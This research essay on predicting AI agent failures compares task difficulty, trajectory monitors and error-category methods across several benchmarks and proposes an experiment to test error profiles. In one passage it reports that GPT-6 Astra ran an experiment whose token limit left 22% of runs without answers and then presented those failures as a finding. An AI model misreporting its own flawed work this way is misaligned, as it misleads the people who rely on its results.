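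### What the task alone predicts

The data include 80,036 software-repair runs by three Llama models in the SWE-agent scaffold, 67,074 by a Qwen model in another scaffold, and 6,834 by 17 models on LiveClawBench, which covers ten kinds of work. Two more models attempted 500 software tasks ten times each. Depending on the dataset, a model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 22% to 41% of its tasks. Only those tasks can show whether a predictor distinguishes successful runs from failed ones.

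The table gives results for the SWE-agent runs. The predictor in the top row uses only how often the same model failed the same task in its other runs. Those in the other rows use features of the run so far, such as message lengths, repeated actions, error messages and the variety of tools.

| Information used | Overall AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task difficulty only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
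| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

A forecaster who has never seen a task attempted can't know its failure rate. Predictions from the bug report's text and the software project's name were much weaker, scoring about 0.6 overall. On LiveClawBench, however, predictions made before any run began, using the benchmark's difficulty labels and subject areas, scored 0.826.

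Knowing which model was running helped far less than knowing the difficulty labels and subject areas. On LiveClawBench, a predictor given only which of the 17 models was running scored 0.568. Accuracy is one fact about a model, so a predictor given only accuracy could hardly have scored higher. Adding the model's identity to the difficulty labels and subject areas raised the score from 0.826 to 0.845.

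Like accuracy, an agent's error profile is the same for every task, so on its own it can rank agents but not tasks. To help predict which tasks will fail, a forecaster has to combine the profile with facts about the tasks. For example, if an agent tends to guess missing details, the forecaster needs to know whether a request lacks an order number. The small rise to 0.845 suggests that combining them helps little when the only facts about a task are its difficulty label and subject area. More specific facts might help more.

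There is also little room to improve predictions when the agent has attempted the same task before. On LiveClawBench, predictions from a model's record on a task scored 0.894 overall, those from the trajectory of the current run scored 0.726, and those from both scored 0.923. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the full trajectory, so even a finished run added only 0.029 to the score from earlier attempts. The Brier score stayed at about 0.103, meaning the forecast probabilities got no closer to the outcomes.

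### Stopping a run early

Early signs in a trajectory are weak evidence about the run it comes from, even though that is the run it should be most useful for judging. For the Qwen model, within-task scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns. EarlyEval, a monitor released by other researchers, scored 0.72 overall on those runs before the agent had done anything, but exactly 0.500 within tasks. Predictors that use a model's internal activity averaged about 0.51. The early monitors ranged from roughly 0.50 to 0.55.

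Signs of failure are clearer later in a run and in weaker models. Among the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task score was 0.832 for the weakest and only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but the trend suggests that failures may become harder to predict from an agent's behavior as agents improve.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to calculate how good a monitor must be before stopping runs early increases the number of tasks solved. On one set of software tasks, the monitor needed a within-task score of at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. On the Qwen runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million.

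Choosing tasks by difficulty worked much better. With 2 million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when the replay favored tasks the model was likely to solve with few tokens, compared with 53 when the replay took tasks in turn.

These thresholds apply when the goal is to save computation. A weaker warning might still be worthwhile if a bad run could issue a wrong refund and a short pause would do little harm. Some monitors work better when they wait before raising an alarm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that raises no alarm in the first 20 steps and has reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4%.

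None of these monitors uses labeled kinds of error, so labels might still give better warnings. The AI monitor in *Failure as a Process* gives some reason to doubt this, because it rarely warned in time even though it could read the run itself.

### Long runs and early edits

An apparent sign of failure can reverse when researchers compare runs on the same task. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but every agent took more steps on harder tasks. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

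Longer runs don't necessarily cause success. Each agent attempted each task once, so comparing runs of the same task means comparing different agents, and the better agents may work longer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on the same task, using another set of software tasks. During the first ten turns, the length of the run so far scored 0.502 to 0.503, which is practically chance.

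An agent's habits are also hard to separate from its accuracy. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (correlation −0.78). These habits changed little between simple and complex repairs, so they look like stable traits.

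Early editing is close to one kind of error, acting before establishing the facts. But the rankings by early editing and by accuracy have a correlation of −0.78, so they share about 61% of their variation, and accuracy already provides much of the information that early editing does.

The kind of error can also depend on the task rather than the agent. All 19 agents failed the same 12 of the 500 tasks, although each of these tasks required changing at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12, but in ten it failed because it misjudged where to make the fix or how far to extend it.

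In one case, a plotting program doubled the resolution of a figure each time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files that control the display, but the correct three-line fix was in the code that saves the figure. A developer who knows about such failures could predict that agents will struggle wherever a fault appears in one part of a program but originates in another. This prediction would be based on a kind of error, but it would be the same for every agent.

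The tasks that a closely related agent failed may be more informative. Two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, compared with about 67% expected by chance given their accuracies. Shared task difficulty explains part of the excess, but agents with different models in the same scaffold agreed on only 47% to 88% of tasks.

### Questions that defeat the same models

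*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test questions mainly by which models get them wrong, with a small weight for the questions' content. If the same four models fail a question about law and a question about programming, the two questions will probably be in the same group.

Saban began with 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and results from 18 models, then sorted the 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed into 25 groups. For each test, Saban set one model aside, built the groups from the other 17, and predicted the groups in which the excluded model would fail more than half the questions.

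| Forecast based on | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote of the other models | 0.74 |
| The five most similar models | 0.84 |
| The single most similar model | 0.88 |

The majority vote is a weak baseline because it ignores how good the missing model is, even though the 18 models' pass rates ranged from 4.7% to 76.8%. The most similar model will usually have similar accuracy, so accuracy could account for much of the gain from 0.74 to 0.88. The comparison doesn't include a forecast based on the missing model's own accuracy, which would have tested this.

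Saban also used the groups to choose a small sample of questions for ranking a new model's weak areas. The rankings were scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Fifty questions spread across the groups gave a τ of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for 50 spread across the benchmarks and 0.34 for 50 chosen at random. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.81 means that about 90% of pairs of areas are in the right order, and 0.34 means about 67%.

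With 100 questions, the groups no longer had an advantage (0.74, against 0.76 for questions spread across the benchmarks). With 500, a method that picked the questions it was least sure about ranked the weak areas perfectly, while the groups scored 0.82. The groups are therefore useful mainly when testing is too expensive to use many questions.

Saban's grouping doesn't record what a wrong answer was like, so the groups are not kinds of error. If one model misread a question and another guessed wrong, the question would count as a failure for both. When Saban applied the method to 363 longer conversations, the largest group was the 162 that all five models failed. These included tests of ambiguity, format and style, and keeping track of accumulating constraints.

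The results therefore support forecasts based on a profile of weak areas, as did the earlier study of compressed models, but not on the kinds of mistakes a model makes. The main test also used single questions rather than agent runs. Saban contrasts this work with PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark that also holds out whole models but tests predictions about individual questions.

### Forecasts from behavior codes

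*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing kinds of error. Its tool, AutoTraceGT, automates grounded theory, a method that social scientists use on interviews. An AI model reads records of agents' runs and writes short descriptions, called codes, of what the agent does. Other models merge the codes into categories and stop when new batches of runs add few new ones. One category is clicking a button on a web page and then declaring the job done without checking the result.

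To forecast which runs would fail, Lu and colleagues used about 2,000 runs from each of three sources. They built the categories from training runs only. A model read the first half of every run and marked which categories appeared, alone or together. A standard classifier then used those marks to predict whether the run would fail.

They compared this with several simpler methods. In one, a model saw some examples, then read the half-finished run and predicted its outcome directly. In another, a model wrote all the categories at once from examples. A third grouped runs into ten clusters by how similar their text was. The table gives each method's AUROC when GPT-5-mini did the coding.

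| Forecast based on | Customer service | Web browsing | Software repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model's direct prediction | 0.531 | 0.635 | 0.702 |
| Quickly written categories | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.724 |
| AutoTraceGT's categories | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Both sets of categories | 0.699 | 0.788 | 0.772 |
| Clusters of similar text | 0.687 | 0.620 | 0.767 |

Categorizing what an agent does clearly works better than asking a model for a direct prediction. AutoTraceGT's careful procedure helped less consistently, since the quickly written categories beat it on customer service and nearly matched it on web browsing.

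The bottom row gives a bigger reason for doubt. Its clusters group runs with similar text, which are often about similar tasks, so they may mainly measure task difficulty. Yet they did better than AutoTraceGT's categories on customer service and almost as well on software repair. Web browsing was the only area where the categories clearly added something that the clusters missed.

Lu and colleagues also split the data by run rather than by task, so attempts at the same task could appear in both the training and the test data. A classifier could then learn to recognize hard tasks from the behavior they usually produce. None of the forecasts in the table uses the task's failure rate or the agent's accuracy, so they can't show how much the categories would improve a prediction based on either.

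Another problem with cutting each run in half is that the length of the half reveals the length of the whole, which nobody watching a live run would know. A longer excerpt also gives every category more chances to appear. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect of knowing where a run ends in a different monitor. It scored 0.630 when given the first quarter of each run and 0.566 when given a similar number of turns chosen without that knowledge.

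Labels from finished runs are even weaker evidence. *From Features to Actions* (2026) reports that on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, poor tool choices appeared in 48% of failed runs and in no successful ones. But only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. Even if poor tool choices were just as common in successful runs, there would be a 27% chance of finding none in two runs.

### What a single score leaves out

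Benchmark accuracy misses important differences in how models perform at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable.

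Models with similar index scores don't always show such a gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of similar tasks, in which the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Their index scores were 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

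A better choice of accuracy score, rather than the kinds of error, could supply the missing information. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. A buyer with software work could use the software engineering score without examining any mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues go beyond accuracy with twelve measures of reliability, including how consistent an agent is from run to run. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

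In the earlier Epoch round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a graph so crowded that it was hard to read. A manager might reasonably check Astra's next experiment more closely and send Fable's next graph to a designer. But one example from each model is too few to establish an error profile, and neither example explains the 17-point gap between their successors.

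### An experiment that could settle it

No published study appears to have tested whether the kinds of errors agents make predict their failures on new tasks better than accuracy does, though there may be one. The problems with existing studies suggest how to design such a test.

A researcher could run 30 agents in the same scaffold, each built on a different model so that agents sharing a model wouldn't count as separate evidence. The researcher would split 600 tasks into halves that share no templates. Equal halves make sense because *AgentHabit* (2026), which identified agents by matching their behavior across separate sets of everyday tasks, did so best when the two sets were similar in size.

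The first half would supply the error profiles. Each agent would attempt its 300 tasks once, and readers would label the failures without knowing which agent produced them. If the agents failed about 30% of the time, each profile would be based on about 90 failures.

The kinds of error should be broad enough that each covers many failures. *ProbeAgent* describes failures in much finer detail. In one example, an agent asked for a JSON file (a common data format) keeps researching until the run ends and never creates the file. Such a specific description would make an unusually clear forecast, but the study produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures. That is about two failures per description, which is too few to estimate how often an agent makes each error.

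Every agent would then attempt the second half in three versions: one unchanged, one with more required steps, and one missing a fact that the agent could get by asking. Before these runs, the researcher would record a prediction for each agent. Agents that omit steps unusually often for their accuracy should lose more on the longer version, and agents that guess should lose more on the incomplete one.

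The main outcome for each agent would be its failure rate on the incomplete version minus its failure rate on the longer version. The main predictor would be its guesses minus its omissions, as a share of its failures in the first half. The researcher would then test whether the two correlate across the 30 agents after controlling for accuracy.

The profile should also have to beat other forecasts of each agent's failure rates:

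- The agent's accuracy in the first half, adjusted for how much each version hurt the other agents.
- The profile of a different agent with similar accuracy.
- The agent's accuracy on the longest and the vaguest tasks in the first half, which requires no reading of trajectories.
- Twenty trial runs in the new conditions.

Trial runs on the new work are a strong alternative to profiling an agent's errors. If the agent's true failure rate is 40%, 20 runs estimate it with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and 100 runs reduce that to 5. Profiling 90 failures at 20 minutes each would take a person 30 hours. A profile would therefore be most valuable where trial runs are dangerous or expensive, or where the new work doesn't exist yet.

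For these comparisons, the researcher should report how far the forecasts miss on average, in percentage points. For forecasts about individual tasks, the researcher should calculate AUROC only among agents attempting the same version of the same task, so that recognizing hard tasks can't raise the score.

The number of agents matters more than the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, after allowing for accuracy, a researcher needs about

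n ≈ 4 + (2.8 / arctanh r)²

agents. That is 15 for a correlation of 0.7, 30 for 0.5 and 86 for 0.3. Sampling error would also weaken the correlation. Suppose agents' true values have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on the predictor and 10 on the outcome. With 90 labeled failures and 300 runs per version, a true correlation of about 0.6 would then show up as 0.5, and labeling mistakes would lower it further.

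Even a clear positive result could have modest practical value. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical prediction error by only 13%, for example from 10 points to 8.7. The researcher should therefore decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the time spent reading the agents' mistakes.

The experiment would take 36,000 runs, about half as many as the Qwen set alone. Only the roughly 2,700 failures in the first half of the runs would need labels, because programs could check the outcomes in the second half. Labeling those failures by hand would take about 900 hours, though AI judges could do most of it.

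An easier first test could use the public LiveClawBench runs. The benchmark sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, with average failure rates of 31%, 71% and 96%. A researcher could profile the kinds of errors the 17 models make on the easiest level, then try to predict whose success rates would fall most on the middle level, since nearly every attempt fails on the hardest. This test would not separate the effect of longer tasks from that of incomplete ones. With only 17 models, it would also probably detect only correlations of about 0.65 or higher, so a negative result would not rule out a weaker link.
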